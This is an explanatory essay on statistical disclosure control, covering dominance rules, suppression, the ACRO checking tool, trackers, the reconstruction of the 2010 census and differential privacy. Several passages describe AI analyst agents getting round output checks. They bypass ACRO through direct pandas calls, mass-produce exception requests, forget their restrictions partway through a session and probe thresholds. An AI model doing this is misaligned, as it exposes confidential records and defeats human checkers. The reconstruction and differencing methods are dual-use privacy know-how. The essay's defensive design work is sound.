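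This test is the p% rule. In the Government Analysis Function's version, the checker subtracts the m largest contributions from the total, and the remainder must be at least p% of the largest contribution. With m = 2, the remainder is 6 + 4 = 10. The table fails if p is 15, because the remainder must then be at least 12 (15% of 80), but passes if p is 10, because the minimum is then 8. Some offices set m at 3 in case the second and third firms pool what they know. The remainder is then 4, and the table fails at both values of p.

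The guidance advises offices to keep p secret, and the same example shows why. If the second firm knows that the table passed with p = 10, it knows that the two smallest firms together have at least a tenth of the largest firm's turnover. This means 1.1 times the largest firm's turnover can be at most £90 million, so that turnover is at most £81.8 million. The second firm's estimate is now only about 2% too high.

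The N-K rule instead limits the share of the total that the few largest contributors may hold. The two rules can give different results for the same data. Ritchie gives a list of twenty values in which the largest are £2,301 and £624 and most of the others are £4. The eighteen smallest add up to about 13% of the largest, so the list passes a p% rule at 10, but it fails an N-K rule that requires the top two to hold less than 90% of the total. Twenty contributors would meet any ordinary threshold for the number of contributors. The four cement firms would be too few for British business statistics, because the Statistics of Trade Act requires at least five returns behind every figure.

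Ritchie doubts that dominance matters much in practice, since companies such as BP and Shell probably know far more about each other than they could learn from a table. That is plausible for oil companies but less so for a footballer in a small village, whose pay a reader might guess from the village's average. A total doesn't show how much of it comes from one contributor, so someone has to check for dominance in the underlying records.

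### Hiding, merging and rounding

When a cell fails a test, the obvious remedy is to blank it out, which statisticians call suppression. In a row of 3, 14 and 20 with a total of 37, hiding the 3 achieves nothing, because 37 − 14 − 20 = 3. The checker has to hide another cell as well, a step called secondary suppression. If the 14 also goes, the reader learns only that the two hidden numbers add up to 17. But most tables have column totals too:

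| | North | Midlands | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3 | 14 | 20 | 37 |
| Women | 12 | 15 | 18 | 45 |
| Total | 15 | 29 | 38 | 82 |

With the 3 and the 14 hidden, a reader can still work out the 3 from the first column, since 15 − 12 = 3. The checker must also hide the 12 and the 15. The first cell could then be anything from 0 to 15, but protecting it requires hiding four of the table's six cells.

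UK LLC says one of its most common reasons for refusing an output is that a reader could work out a hidden count. Ritchie advises researchers against hiding additional cells to prevent this (secondary suppression), because it is easy to get wrong in a large table and removes harmless results. It is simpler to leave out the totals or recalculate them without the hidden cells. Statistics offices use programs such as tauArgus to choose which cells to hide, even across several tables. *Quantitative Data*, a page on a website for output checkers, describes these programs as poorly suited to research because someone has to write a new description for every table.

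The Government Analysis Function recommends trying to merge categories before hiding anything, and Ritchie gives researchers the same advice. In one of Ritchie's tables, 8 women went to a college and 4 to a vocational school, so the researcher combines them into a group of 12. Every number in the new table is true. The researcher is also likely to use the new categories in other tables, which makes it harder to learn anything by subtracting one table from another. The drawback is that readers can no longer see the small groups, as with the hospital's oldest patients.

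Rounding keeps every cell but makes it less exact. Rounded to the nearest 5, the row of 3, 14 and 20 becomes 5, 15 and 20, but its total of 37 becomes 35, so the row no longer adds up. Such mismatches can reveal the true numbers. Suppose a row has four cells of 3. Each one rounds to 5, and the total of 12 rounds to 10. The smallest count that rounds to 5 is 3, so the four cells must add up to at least 12, and 12 is the largest count that rounds to 10. A reader can conclude that every cell is exactly 3. Controlled rounding prevents this by rounding each number up or down as needed to make the table add up. The first row could become 5, 15 and 20, with a total of 40. The Government Analysis Function prefers this method and says that any published percentages should be calculated from the rounded counts.

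A statistics office can also add random noise to its figures, but this has become politically contentious in the United States. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce declared noise inconsistent with its policies for official statistics. According to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), the order leaves the Census Bureau with suppression and "coarsening", which includes merging, rounding and reporting ranges. The department told NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in its figures (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). John Abowd, formerly the Census Bureau's chief scientist, replied that the new policy was guaranteed to drastically reduce detail. The hospital's table supports Abowd's point for small groups, since the only version that passed had lost half its rows.

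### Charts and models

In a scatter plot, every dot is one record. Ritchie would release a plot of hourly wages against age, based on 2002 data, in which a 19-year-old earns about £70 an hour. The recommended method is to assume that an output is safe and then look for a plausible chain of events that would lead to someone being identified. The teenager might be a footballer or an actor, but it seems very unlikely that anyone would work out who it is. The decision would be different if the data came from a single company and the highest dot was obviously the chief executive.

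This reasoning depends on how much effort identification takes, and the guide dates from 2023, before AI agents made it so much easier. The effort also depends on the file format, because reading exact values off a blurry picture is laborious, but a chart saved in SVG format contains the exact position of every dot.

A maximum usually belongs to one person, and it also shows that nobody else in the data has a higher value. Rounding rarely helps, because a salary high enough to attract interest will still do so when rounded. A minimum can be harmless if it only reflects the law, as when the lowest wage in a table is the legal minimum.

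For percentiles, the checker counts the people on each side of the dividing line. In a survey of 80 women and 132 men, the top tenth of earners in each group consists of 8 women and 13 men. With a threshold of ten, the 90th percentile wage can be released for men but not for women. The median can be released for both, even if only one person earns exactly that amount. Percentiles that are close together need more care because few people may fall between them. Among 100 people, only one falls between the 10th and 11th percentiles.

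A regression estimates how an outcome such as income depends on several characteristics at once. Each coefficient (estimated effect) is calculated from all the records together, and the individual records normally can't be worked out from it, so checkers usually release coefficients after two quick tests. The first is that the model should have at least ten residual degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of records minus the number of coefficients. A model with almost as many coefficients as records reproduces the data. The second test is whether the model is saturated, meaning that it has a separate term for every combination of its categories and is therefore equivalent to a table. Ritchie describes a training exam that included a regression of wages on sex, on being white, and on the two combined. The vast majority of candidates failed to notice that adding up the coefficients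 gives the average wage of each of the four groups.

A nearly empty category can also reveal an exact value. Suppose a model predicts income as £20,000, plus £500 for each year of experience, plus an amount that depends on occupation. If the data contain only one organ-builder, the software will choose the amount for organ-builders that fits her income exactly, say £15,000. Anyone who knows that she has worked for 40 years can calculate her income as £20,000 + £20,000 + £15,000 = £55,000. Ritchie thinks checkers can ignore this risk because the intruder has to know every other characteristic in the model. That is reasonable for a model with thirty variables, but a smaller model might use only age, sex and occupation, which a neighbour could easily know. The test for degrees of freedom does not prevent this, since a survey of 800 people passes it easily even if one category has a single member.

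### Statbarns

Analysts use too many different statistics for each to have its own rules. The SACRO project (Semi-Automatic Checking of Research Outputs), which produced Ritchie's guide, therefore sorted them into 14 groups called statbarns, after the way a farmer keeps different animals in different barns. The statistics in a statbarn have a similar mathematical form, carry the same risks and need the same remedies. For example, pie charts and histograms belong with tables of counts. Means belong with totals, because a reader who knows the number of people can calculate one from the other.

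Here are seven of the groups:

| Statbarn | Example | Class | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Table of counts | Unsafe | Threshold, groups at 0% or 100% |
| Means and totals | Average wage | Unsafe | Threshold, dominance |
| Position | Median | Unsafe | Enough people on each side |
| Extreme values | Highest salary | Unsafe | Whether it is informative |
| Odds and risk ratios | Risk for smokers against non-smokers | Unsafe | The table of counts behind the ratio |
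| Coefficients of association | Regression coefficients | Safe | Degrees of freedom, saturation |
| Non-linear concentration ratios | Herfindahl index | Safe | Index below a limit such as 0.81 |

Someone has to check each "unsafe" result individually, whereas a "safe" one needs only a routine test because its mathematical form protects people whatever the data. Green (2024) argues that this grouping makes automatic checking feasible, because the only information a program needs is which statbarn a result belongs to.

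Some of the classifications are still provisional, and the Herfindahl index shows why they should be. Economists use the index to measure how far a few firms control a market, by squaring each firm's share and adding the squares. For the four cement firms it is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.0036 + 0.0016 = 0.6552, well below the suggested limit of 0.81. The largest share cannot exceed the square root of the index, which is 80.9%. It also cannot be below 77.9%, because the index would then be lower than 0.6552 even if a single rival held the rest of the market. An outsider who knows only the index can therefore place the largest firm's share between 78% and 81%. Ritchie argues in the index's defence that a share means little without the market's total, but such totals are often public. A checker would do well to treat this "safe" statistic as unsafe when the firms are few and well known.

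Smith, Padiya and colleagues (2025) point out in *A formal model for reasoning about output disclosure risks and mitigations* that different checking programs often test for different risks. They used the statbarns to write a specification that both people and computers can read, so that users can compare these programs.

### Fixed rules or judgement?

Checkers disagree about how strictly to apply these tests. A threshold of ten is a hard limit in a rules-based system but a rule of thumb in a principles-based one. There, a researcher may ask for an exception if the output is not disclosive, the detail matters to the research, and such requests are rare. The checker may also be stricter, for instance when the data are especially sensitive. According to *Quantitative Data*, official statistics mostly follow fixed rules, while all the major British secure environments for social science and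 public health, except in Northern Ireland, follow principles.

Fixed rules make decisions consistent, so the same table gets the same answer on any day and from any checker. Researchers know in advance what will pass, and nobody can persuade a checker to waive the limit. A program can apply the rules without understanding the research, which suits services such as Norway's microdata.no, where users submit commands to run on data they cannot see.

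The case for principles is that every fixed threshold is wrong for some outputs. Ritchie gives the example of a finding that none of the children on free school meals had their own computer. This is a class disclosure, but it may matter enough for public policy that someone senior should decide whether to publish it. Allowing exceptions can even make a system safer, because an organisation can set a high threshold without blocking every useful result below it. Ritchie adds that most research organisations that claim to have fixed rules sometimes relax them anyway, which creates delay and uncertainty.

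The case for fixed rules is stronger when the analyst is an AI agent. The principles-based system assumes a trained researcher who acts in good faith and has limited time, and Ritchie's guide explicitly leaves deliberate deception to other safeguards. An agent can write a plausible exception request for each of twenty tables with almost no effort, so requiring requests to be important and rare no longer limits them much. A sensible compromise would be to hold agents to hard limits and accept exception requests only from a named person who has read the output.

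### How ACRO checks results as they are made

A program can check outputs after the analysis or during it. After the analysis, someone has to explain to the program what each table shows, which can take longer than checking it by hand. ACRO, the SACRO project's free software, works during the analysis, when the original records are still available. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs*, describe how it works:

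1. The staff of the secure environment put their limits in a settings file. By default, ACRO requires ten people per cell and ten degrees of freedom, sets p at 10%, requires the top two contributors to hold less than 90% of a total, and treats zeros as disclosive.
2. The analyst uses ordinary commands with a prefix. In the programming language Python, for example, `acro.crosstab` replaces `pandas.crosstab` and takes the same instructions. There are also versions for R and Stata.
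3. ACRO makes the table and, behind the scenes, more tables of the same shape that hold the number of people in each cell and the measures of dominance. It compares these with the limits and shows the analyst a grid in which each cell reads "ok" or names the tests that it failed. If suppression is on, ACRO also blanks out the failed cells.
4. The analyst deletes unwanted outputs, adds comments, and gives a reason for requesting any output that failed. (The sample request in the paper reads "Trust me, I'm a professor!")
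5. The command `finalise` saves the outputs and a report in a folder. A human checker opens the folder in a viewer that marks the failed cells in red and shows the analyst's comments, then approves or rejects each output. The viewer packs up only the approved ones for release.

A pass means only that the output meets the minimum standard staff would otherwise have checked by hand. This could still save them a lot of work, since Ritchie cites an estimate that 90% of requests are routine.

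These commands are useful to an AI analyst, and a model that can write ordinary pandas code has almost nothing new to learn. ACRO can test for dominance, which the agent would probably miss by looking at a total. It also shows which cell failed and why, so the agent can, for example, merge two age bands and try again before anyone has to review the output. Most importantly, the test result doesn't depend on the agent's judgement of what is confidential, which proved unreliable in the Singaporean and Korean tests.

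However, ACRO tests only the results that pass through it. An agent can bypass it by calling pandas directly or putting a number in a sentence. ACRO's documentation lists complex charts, time series and machine learning models among the things it doesn't support. Preen and colleagues had also yet to add a planned test for nearly empty categories in regressions. ACRO flags negative values for human review, so it should catch a missing income coded as −1, but not one miscoded as 1, as in the RRBench experiment. ACRO also prints its settings, including p, at the start of each session, so a session log would reveal a number that statistics offices try to keep secret.

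Recent changes to the R version of ACRO make it easier for an agent to work alone. According to the change log from AI-SDC, the group that maintains the software, analysts have been able to switch suppression on and off during a session since February 2026. ACRO now adds the exception message itself when it suppresses cells, and `finalise` no longer stops to ask questions unless told to. A checker can therefore no longer treat an exception message as a sign that someone has thought about the output.

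Preen and colleagues say that fully automated checking also misses disclosures that arise from combining several outputs. Suppose an agent makes a pivot table containing the row of 3, 14 and 20. ACRO deletes the 3 and recalculates the total as 34. The agent later makes another table that gives the size of the same group as 37. Each table passes, but anyone who has both can subtract 34 from 37 to recover the deleted 3.

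ACRO doesn't look for such cases because secure environments often have no clear rules about which outputs to compare, and because it examines each result only when the analyst produces it. To compare results later, it would have to find the earlier outputs and know much more about how the analyst made them. The developers are working on a way to flag possible problems within a session, but they intend it to help human checkers, not replace them. Checkers will need the help because an agent that produces twenty versions of a table creates 190 pairs to compare.

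## How can outputs that are each safe disclose someone together?

Recovering the deleted 3 by subtracting 34 from 37 is an example of differencing, which means subtracting one released result from another to get a result for the few people included in only one of them. This can disclose information even when both outputs are correct and pass every test. Suppose an electoral ward has one resident aged 90 or over. One report counts 47 adults in the ward with a certain condition, and another counts 46 adults under 90 with it. Both numbers are far above a threshold of ten, but they differ by one, so the oldest resident has the condition. If the second report had also counted 47, readers would have learned that the oldest resident does not have it.

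Averages can disclose someone in the same way. If 12 people in an office earn £31,000 on average, they earn £372,000 in total. If a second table gives an average of £30,000 for 11 of them, those 11 earn £330,000 and the twelfth earns £42,000. Rounding the averages helps because multiplying an average by the size of the group also multiplies the rounding error. With both averages rounded to the nearest £1,000, a reader could only tell that the twelfth income was between £30,500 and £53,500. Rounding to the nearest £10 would still reveal it to within £115.

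A reader can also find a missing number by elimination. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gives outside researchers summaries of how people use it and withholds any category with too few users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, 70% with "low" frustration and 29% with "medium". The one remaining conversation must be "high", even if the summary leaves that category out.

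Anthropic counts this as a harm only if it helps someone connect an identifiable person with their use of Claude, or learn something confidential about such a person, a small group or an organisation. The conversations are a random sample from a very large number, and outsiders don't know whose they are, so learning that one user was very frustrated doesn't identify anyone. That argument is reasonable for this dataset, but it would be weak for 100 patients in a small hospital, where visitors know who the patients are. Even in Anthropic's case, any further detail about the "high" category would describe a single conversation.

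### Trackers

Some systems let users ask for statistics on any group they like, provided the group is not too small. In 1979 Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed how to get around such a rule by asking only about larger groups. Their example is a database of 12 employees at an imaginary college. Users can ask for the size of a group or its total salary, but the system refuses groups of fewer than two people or more than ten. (Without the upper limit, a user could subtract the total for 11 employees from the total for all 12.)

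Dodd is the college's only female professor of computer science, so the system will not give her salary. A user who knows this asks for the total salary of the women and gets $90,000, then asks for the total for women who are not computer science professors and gets $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. Denning and colleagues call the group in the second question a tracker.

That tracker works only for Dodd. A "general tracker" works for anyone in the database, and most large groups will do. Here is the same attack using the men:

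1. The men earn $104,000 and the women $90,000, so everyone together earns $194,000.
2. The people who are either men or female computer science professors earn $119,000.
3. The people who are either women or female computer science professors earn $90,000. (These are just the women again, since Dodd is one of them.)
4. Adding the last two figures counts Dodd twice and everyone else once. The sum is $209,000, which exceeds the total for everyone by Dodd's $15,000.

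A group can serve as a general tracker if it has at least twice the minimum number of people and leaves at least twice the minimum outside it. In a hospital with 412 patients and a threshold of ten, any group of 20 to 392 patients qualifies. The hospital could rule out general trackers by raising its threshold above a quarter of all patients, to at least 104, but hardly any useful tables would pass. Denning and colleagues add that other attacks may still work.

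The user needs to know enough to single out the target. Someone who knew only that Dodd was a woman in the computer science department would find two such women and could not tell which one earned $15,000. A human checker might wonder why anyone wanted a total for "men or female computer science professors", but a program that tests only the size of the group would allow it.

### Rebuilding a whole dataset

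A tracker extracts one fact at a time and relies on exact answers. Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* that approximate answers can reveal almost everyone's data at once. In their model, each person has one secret value, 0 or 1, such as whether a patient reacted badly to a drug. An attacker names groups of people and receives an approximate count of the ones in each group.

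Suppose the hospital reports how many patients reacted in every possible group among its 400 patients, and no answer is off by more than 5. The attacker looks for any list of 400 zeros and ones, where one means the patient reacted, that fits all the answers to within 5. At least one exists, because the true list fits. Some patients may be wrongly marked as having reacted. For the group made up of these patients, the attacker's list gives a count equal to the size of the group, and the true count is zero. Both counts are within 5 of the hospital's answer, so they are within 10 of each other, and the group has at most 10 members. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly marks at most 10 patients as not having reacted. It is therefore right about at least 380 of the 400. In general, if the errors never exceed E, the attacker gets at most 4E people wrong.

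Nobody could ask about every group, because 400 patients form 2^400 of them. In the practical version of the attack, which is Dinur and Nissim's main result, the attacker asks about randomly chosen groups and uses a standard computer method to find a list that fits the answers. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of people. The attack works as long as the errors are well below the square root of the number of people, which is 20 for the 400 patients. Small errors don't help because two lists that disagree about 100 patients will typically give counts that differ by about five or more for a random half of the patients, so answers accurate to within one or two soon rule out the wrong list.

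Dwork and Roth's textbook calls this the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy" (quoted in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*). But Dinur and Nissim's attacker chooses the questions and knows who is in every group, whereas a statistics office chooses which tables to publish. Later researchers adapted the attack to ordinary tables by assuming that the attacker already knows everything about everyone except one sensitive attribute. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, calls this assumption an important limitation and cites only one known success against real published statistics, which the US Census Bureau carried out on its own tables.

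### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau swapped some households between places before publishing data from the 2010 census. It released individual records only for a sample of people and only for areas of at least 100,000 inhabitants. But it also published over 150 billion statistics, most of them for single blocks, and a block can have just one resident. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, 2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of 308.7 million people.

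Every published number limits what the unknown records can be. In one block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, a table of age and sex shows one man aged 67 to 69. A second table, which covers only white residents who are not Hispanic, also shows one man of that age. He must therefore be white and not Hispanic, which completes his record, and anyone with a directory that lists a 68-year-old man in that block can add his name. A computer found that only one list of 16 people fits all the block's tables.

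Abowd and colleagues then calculated how far two lists that both fit the tables could differ. For 70% of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, the lists could not differ at all. An attacker can do this calculation with public data alone, and so learn which blocks' records are certain. With 32 sets of tables, 83 million people's records were certain, and adding just two more tables about race made another 14.3 million certain. However, these records are certain to match only the Bureau's file after swapping, not people's original answers, and they give most adults' ages in bands.

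Critics objected that guessing would do nearly as well as the Census Bureau's reconstruction. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) filled simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, and found that a randomly chosen age and sex matched someone in the block 52.6% of the time. They expected that if they also guessed the block's most common race and ethnicity, 40.9% of their invented people would match a real person on all four characteristics, compared with the 46.48% the Bureau had reported for its reconstruction. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* calls guessing the majority race a "non-attack", because the census exists to support inferences of that kind.

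The 46.48% is for exact year of age, which the block tables mostly do not give. When ages are grouped into bands, the reconstruction agrees with 91.9% of the confidential responses, although random guesses would also match more often. Ruggles and Van Riper also concede that random guessing does much worse in blocks of fewer than ten people, where their guesses matched age and sex only 2.6% of the time. The Bureau matched just over 20% in those blocks on age, sex, race and ethnicity together.

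Abowd and colleagues accept the critics' point about averages. They linked the rebuilt records to commercial lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, and used them to infer each person's race and ethnicity. These inferences were right 41.2% of the time, while assuming the most common answer in the block was right 45.9% of the time. But they argue that the average is the wrong test, because a breach of confidentiality is an inference that would fail if the person's own record were missing. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of people are white, so a stranger can guess that a resident is white whether or not she filled in the form. The test should therefore focus on people who differ from most of their block in race or ethnicity, are the only person there of their sex and age band, and live in a block where the reconstruction has only one possible solution.

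| Method | Right about everyone | Right about these people |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Most common answer in the block | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block | 39.9% | 20.9% |

This is a convincing reply, though the abstract slightly overstates its scale. The abstract reports correct inferences for 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy, but 3.4 million is the total number of such people. Even with perfect information on age, sex and address, the attack produced an answer for 2.4 million of them and was correct for 2.3 million. With the commercial lists, it was correct for 560,000.

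In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected on different grounds, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each gives people different identities. Given the calculation for the 97 million, this objection does not hold for their blocks, and across the whole country no alternative reconstruction could differ in more than 20.1% of records.

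Even when many different datasets fit the published tables, they may all agree about one household. In *Generate-then-Verify*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied the census tables on households, which cover ten attributes and never revealed every household in a block in their tests. Their program generates up to 100 datasets that fit the tables and keeps the statements that are true in all of them, such as that exactly one household in the block is a Hispanic white woman aged between 65 and 75 who lives alone and owns her home without a mortgage. It then searches for a dataset that fits the tables but makes the statement false, and if none exists, the statement must be true. The program proved that at least one household had a unique combination of eight attributes in about 40% of the blocks, and of six attributes in over 80%. The test used artificial records from the Census Bureau,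 so it exposed no real households.

Some critics also doubt that anyone would bother. Ruggles and Van Riper point out that age, sex and race are not very sensitive and are often available elsewhere. According to *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, there is no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. This is somewhat reassuring about the census, though anyone who had done it would have little reason to make it public. It is much less reassuring about hospital data, where the rebuilt column could be a diagnosis.

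The Bureau added random noise to its 2020 tables. When Abowd and colleagues applied the same method to the 2010 data, the attack was right about the exposed people only 21.7% of the time, about as often as a proportional guess. With half of all households swapped instead, the attack was still right 76.4% of the time. The Department of Commerce's June 2026 order has since ruled out noise in official statistics.

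### More tables and more analysts

An AI analyst can easily produce a thousand tables, which form 499,500 pairs. At one minute per pair, a person would need about four working years to check them. A program can compare the pairs quickly, but it would miss disclosures that only appear when three or more tables are combined. Suppose the hospital reports 19 bad reactions among its 284 patients under 65 and 18 among the 128 who are older. A month later it reports 38 among all 413 patients, who are the same people plus one newcomer. Any two of these groups differ by at least 129 people, so a check of every pair would pass all three figures. But 38 − 19 − 18 = 1, so the newcomer reacted badly. Checking larger sets takes many more comparisons, since a thousand tables form 166 million sets of three and 41 billion sets of four.

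The figures may also come from different analysts. One agent might report the ward's 47 adults to a researcher in March, and another might report the 46 adults under 90 to a colleague in May. Both agents have followed the rules, and neither has a record of the other's output. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Agents Under Attack* that ordinary access controls may miss this kind of leak. These controls check whether a user may run a query, and every query here is allowed. Wang and colleagues add that even within a single session, an agent can lose track of its restrictions as intermediate results accumulate. For example, an agent told not to compare overlapping groups may do so later in the session.

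In their survey, Lahjouji and Colaco identify leaks through combined results and through inference across sessions as the two risks with the least protection. Of the mechanisms they review, only information-flow control covers both. It attaches a label to each value, carries the label through every calculation, and restricts where labelled values may go. For differencing, the label would have to be very detailed. The label "derived from health records" would apply to both the 47 and the 46, but it wouldn't show that the groups differ by one person.

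### Registers and refusals

The most direct defence is to keep a register of everything that has left the secure environment and have a program check it before each new release. Computer scientists call this query auditing. The register has to record which people each figure covers, because the overlap can't be worked out from the figures alone. The program blocks a new count if the group it covers differs from the group behind any earlier count by fewer than ten people.

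Comparing pairs of results would catch both attacks on Dodd's salary, but the newcomer's case involves three figures, so the program also has to check larger combinations. For totals and averages, it can treat each release as an equation and use algebra to test whether any combination isolates one person. Yes-or-no facts are harder to check because knowing that every value is 0 or 1 allows extra deductions. For example, if three patients have a total of three, that one equation is enough to show that all three values are 1. The search that Liu and colleagues use to verify their statements could work here. Before each release, the program would look for a dataset that fits that release and all earlier ones but gives the patient a different answer. If it found none, the release would expose that patient. Liu and colleagues searched blocks of at most 20 households, and such searches can become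 extremely slow on larger data.

A register has other limits. It is itself a confidential file, since it lists who is in every group. It can't include figures that a charity or another hospital has published about the same patients. It also restricts later researchers more than earlier ones, because each release rules out others, and after a few years an ordinary table may conflict with an earlier release.

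A refusal can also disclose information. Suppose the hospital has reported 37 bad reactions among 412 patients, and next month there is one more patient. If the checker releases the new count when it is still 37 but refuses when it is 38, readers can infer from a refusal that the new patient reacted badly. The checker should therefore base its decision on who is in the groups, not on their values, and refuse in both cases. Tests for dominance can't work this way because they depend on the values, so a refusal to publish the cement firms' total suggests that one firm has most of the market. An agent can also widen an age band one year at a time until the system answers, and so learn where the group reaches the threshold.

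### Limiting what can overlap

Fixed categories avoid much of this work. If every analyst must use the same age bands and districts, and each combination of band and district contains at least ten people, subtracting one output from another can only produce figures for one or more whole combinations. But a researcher who needs figures for ages 18 to 21 can't get them if the band runs from 16 to 24. The data also have to stay fixed, because the newcomer in the hospital's second report would be exposed even with fixed categories. The hospital could add new patients in batches of ten or more, but analysts would then be working with older data.

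Another approach is to limit how many people any two results may share. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, in *Secure Databases*, studied how a series of questions can compromise a database. Suppose every total covers ten people and no two totals share more than three. To isolate one person, an attacker has to cancel out the other nine people in a total that includes them. Each further total can cancel at most three of the nine, so the attack needs at least four totals. The limit lengthens an attack but does not prevent it, and it rules out ordinary tables. The hospital could not publish a figure for all 412 patients beside one for the 284 under 65, because the two share 284 people.

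Noise can hide the difference between two results, but an attacker can average it out if the system draws new noise for every answer. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) found that after 16 questions, attackers reconstructed confidential values four to five times more accurately when the system drew new noise each time than when it reused its earlier noisy values.

Anthropic's main protection against someone combining results from different studies to identify people is to draw a fresh random sample for each study, from its own time period. In its 2026 pilot, three research groups each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Subtracting one group's figures from another's would give nothing useful, because the figures describe different conversations. Separate samples do not protect against combining results within a single study, and Anthropic says it would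 reconsider the risk if several studies shared a sample or followed the same users over time.

Most holders of restricted data can't copy this approach. Denning and colleagues noted in 1979 that protection by sampling is suitable only for very large databases. A hospital with 412 patients on a drug needs nearly all of them in every analysis. A study such as *Next Steps* is valuable because it returns to the same people for decades, and every new table about them can overlap with all the earlier ones.

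## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of any output. A hospital that can't draw a fresh sample for every study can use it to release overlapping results and still know how much they reveal together. The limit applies to the program that produces the outputs, and that program has to include randomness, usually as added noise.

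In symbols, a program M is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible outputs and every pair of datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them lacks one person's record. A smaller ε (epsilon) is a stricter limit. At ε = 0 the data could have no effect on the output at all.

Suppose a patient is deciding whether to let the hospital use her record, but fears that her insurer will read the results and raise her premium. Let D be the data with her record, D′ the data without it, and S the set of results that would lead the insurer to charge her more. If the chance of a higher premium is 10% without her record, then at ε = 0.1 it is at most about 11% with it, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. At ε = 1 it is at most about 27%. At ε = 5 the factor is about 148, and the definition allows the chance to exceed 99%. These limits hold whatever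 the insurer already knows, so the hospital doesn't have to guess what other information anyone has.

Many systems use a looser version of the definition, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side. δ has to be very small, because a program that published the whole dataset once in a million runs, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy this version with a δ of one in a million.

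### Noise for a count

The standard way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds noise x drawn with probability density

p(x) = (1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b), where b = Δ/ε.

Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one person's record can change the true answer. For a count, Δ is 1, so b is 1/ε.

To see why this works, suppose that 12 patients had a bad reaction if the woman's record is in the data and 11 if it isn't, and that the hospital publishes 15. The noise would be 3 with her record and 4 without it. Noise of 3 is more likely than noise of 4 by a factor of e^(−3ε)/e^(−4ε) = e^ε, which is the most the definition allows. Whatever number the hospital publishes, the two amounts of noise differ in size by at most 1, so the factor is never larger.

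The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε. At ε = 0.1 that is about 14, which is larger than a cell count of 12. The published figure for that cell would be off by more than 12 about 30% of the time, and half of those errors would make it negative. At ε = 1 the standard deviation is about 1.4, and 95% of answers fall within 3 of the truth. The noise is the same size for a group of 12 as for a group of 20,000, where even an error of 30 hardly matters.

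This noise also protects against differencing. If noise at ε = 1 were added to each of the earlier ward's two counts (47 adults, 46 of them under 90), the difference between the counts would have a standard deviation of 2, so it would reveal little about the oldest resident.

Totals need more noise because one record can change them by more. To cover the largest of the four cement firms, Δ would have to be at least £80 million. At ε = 1, the noise would then have a standard deviation of £113 million, on a true total of £100 million. For incomes, a statistician can cap each person's contribution, for example at £100,000, and accept that the total will leave out any income above the cap. Capping the cement firms' contributions low enough to reduce the noise to a useful level would make the total meaningless.

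### How the cost adds up

If a program gives two answers with fresh noise, the factors for the two answers multiply, so their ε values add up, a rule called basic composition. Fifty answers at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 5, and the limit on the ratio of probabilities grows from about 1.1 to about 148. Someone who was 50% sure that the woman was among the patients with bad reactions could become at most 52.5% sure after one answer, and at most 99.3% sure after fifty. If the hospital accepts a δ of one in a million, more careful accounting gives a total ε of about 4.2 instead of 5.

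Two other rules help limit the total privacy loss. The first, parallel composition, says that if several answers cover groups with nobody in common, the total loss is only the largest loss from any one answer. A table of bad reactions by age band therefore loses no more privacy than a single count, because each patient is in only one band. The second, post-processing, says that calculating something from an answer that already has its noise adds no privacy loss, provided the calculation doesn't go back to the data.

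An AI analyst that explores freely uses up a privacy budget quickly. Suppose the hospital allows ε = 1 in total and the agent asks 200 overlapping questions before it starts writing. If it spreads the budget evenly, each answer gets ε = 0.005 and noise with a standard deviation of 283, in a dataset of 412 patients. Lin and Slavković, in *Data Privacy in the AI Era and Implications for Survey Practice*, warn that AI makes privacy risk accumulate faster because it makes it easy to reuse data repeatedly and to choose each question based on earlier answers. An agent with a budget would have to work more like a survey designer and decide which few tables it needs before requesting any.

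The guarantee also depends on the agent seeing only the noisy answers. Suppose it reads the exact records, notices the organ-builder, and then asks for a noisy count of organ-builders with liver failure. If the report includes that count, the choice of question reveals her presence in the data, however much noise the answer contains.

### An interface that keeps a budget

The agent therefore has to work through an interface that stands between it and the records. GovTech Singapore's *Introduction & Core Concepts* compares using such a budget to shopping with a fixed sum of money. At the hospital, the interface could work like this:

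1. The hospital sets a total for the dataset, say ε = 1, and opens a ledger.
2. The agent describes a group, asks for a count or total, and states how much ε it wants to spend.
3. The interface works out how much one person could change the answer, and so how much noise to add.
4. It checks that the charge fits within what is left and enters it in the ledger. Only then does it calculate the answer and add the noise.
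5. It stores the noisy answer, and gives the same one without charge if anyone repeats the question.
6. When the budget is spent, it refuses all new questions.

A refusal reveals nothing about the patients because it depends only on the ledger. If two agents share a ledger, the interface also limits their combined privacy loss, even if neither has access to the other's reports. With separate budgets of ε = 1 each, their combined loss could reach ε = 2.

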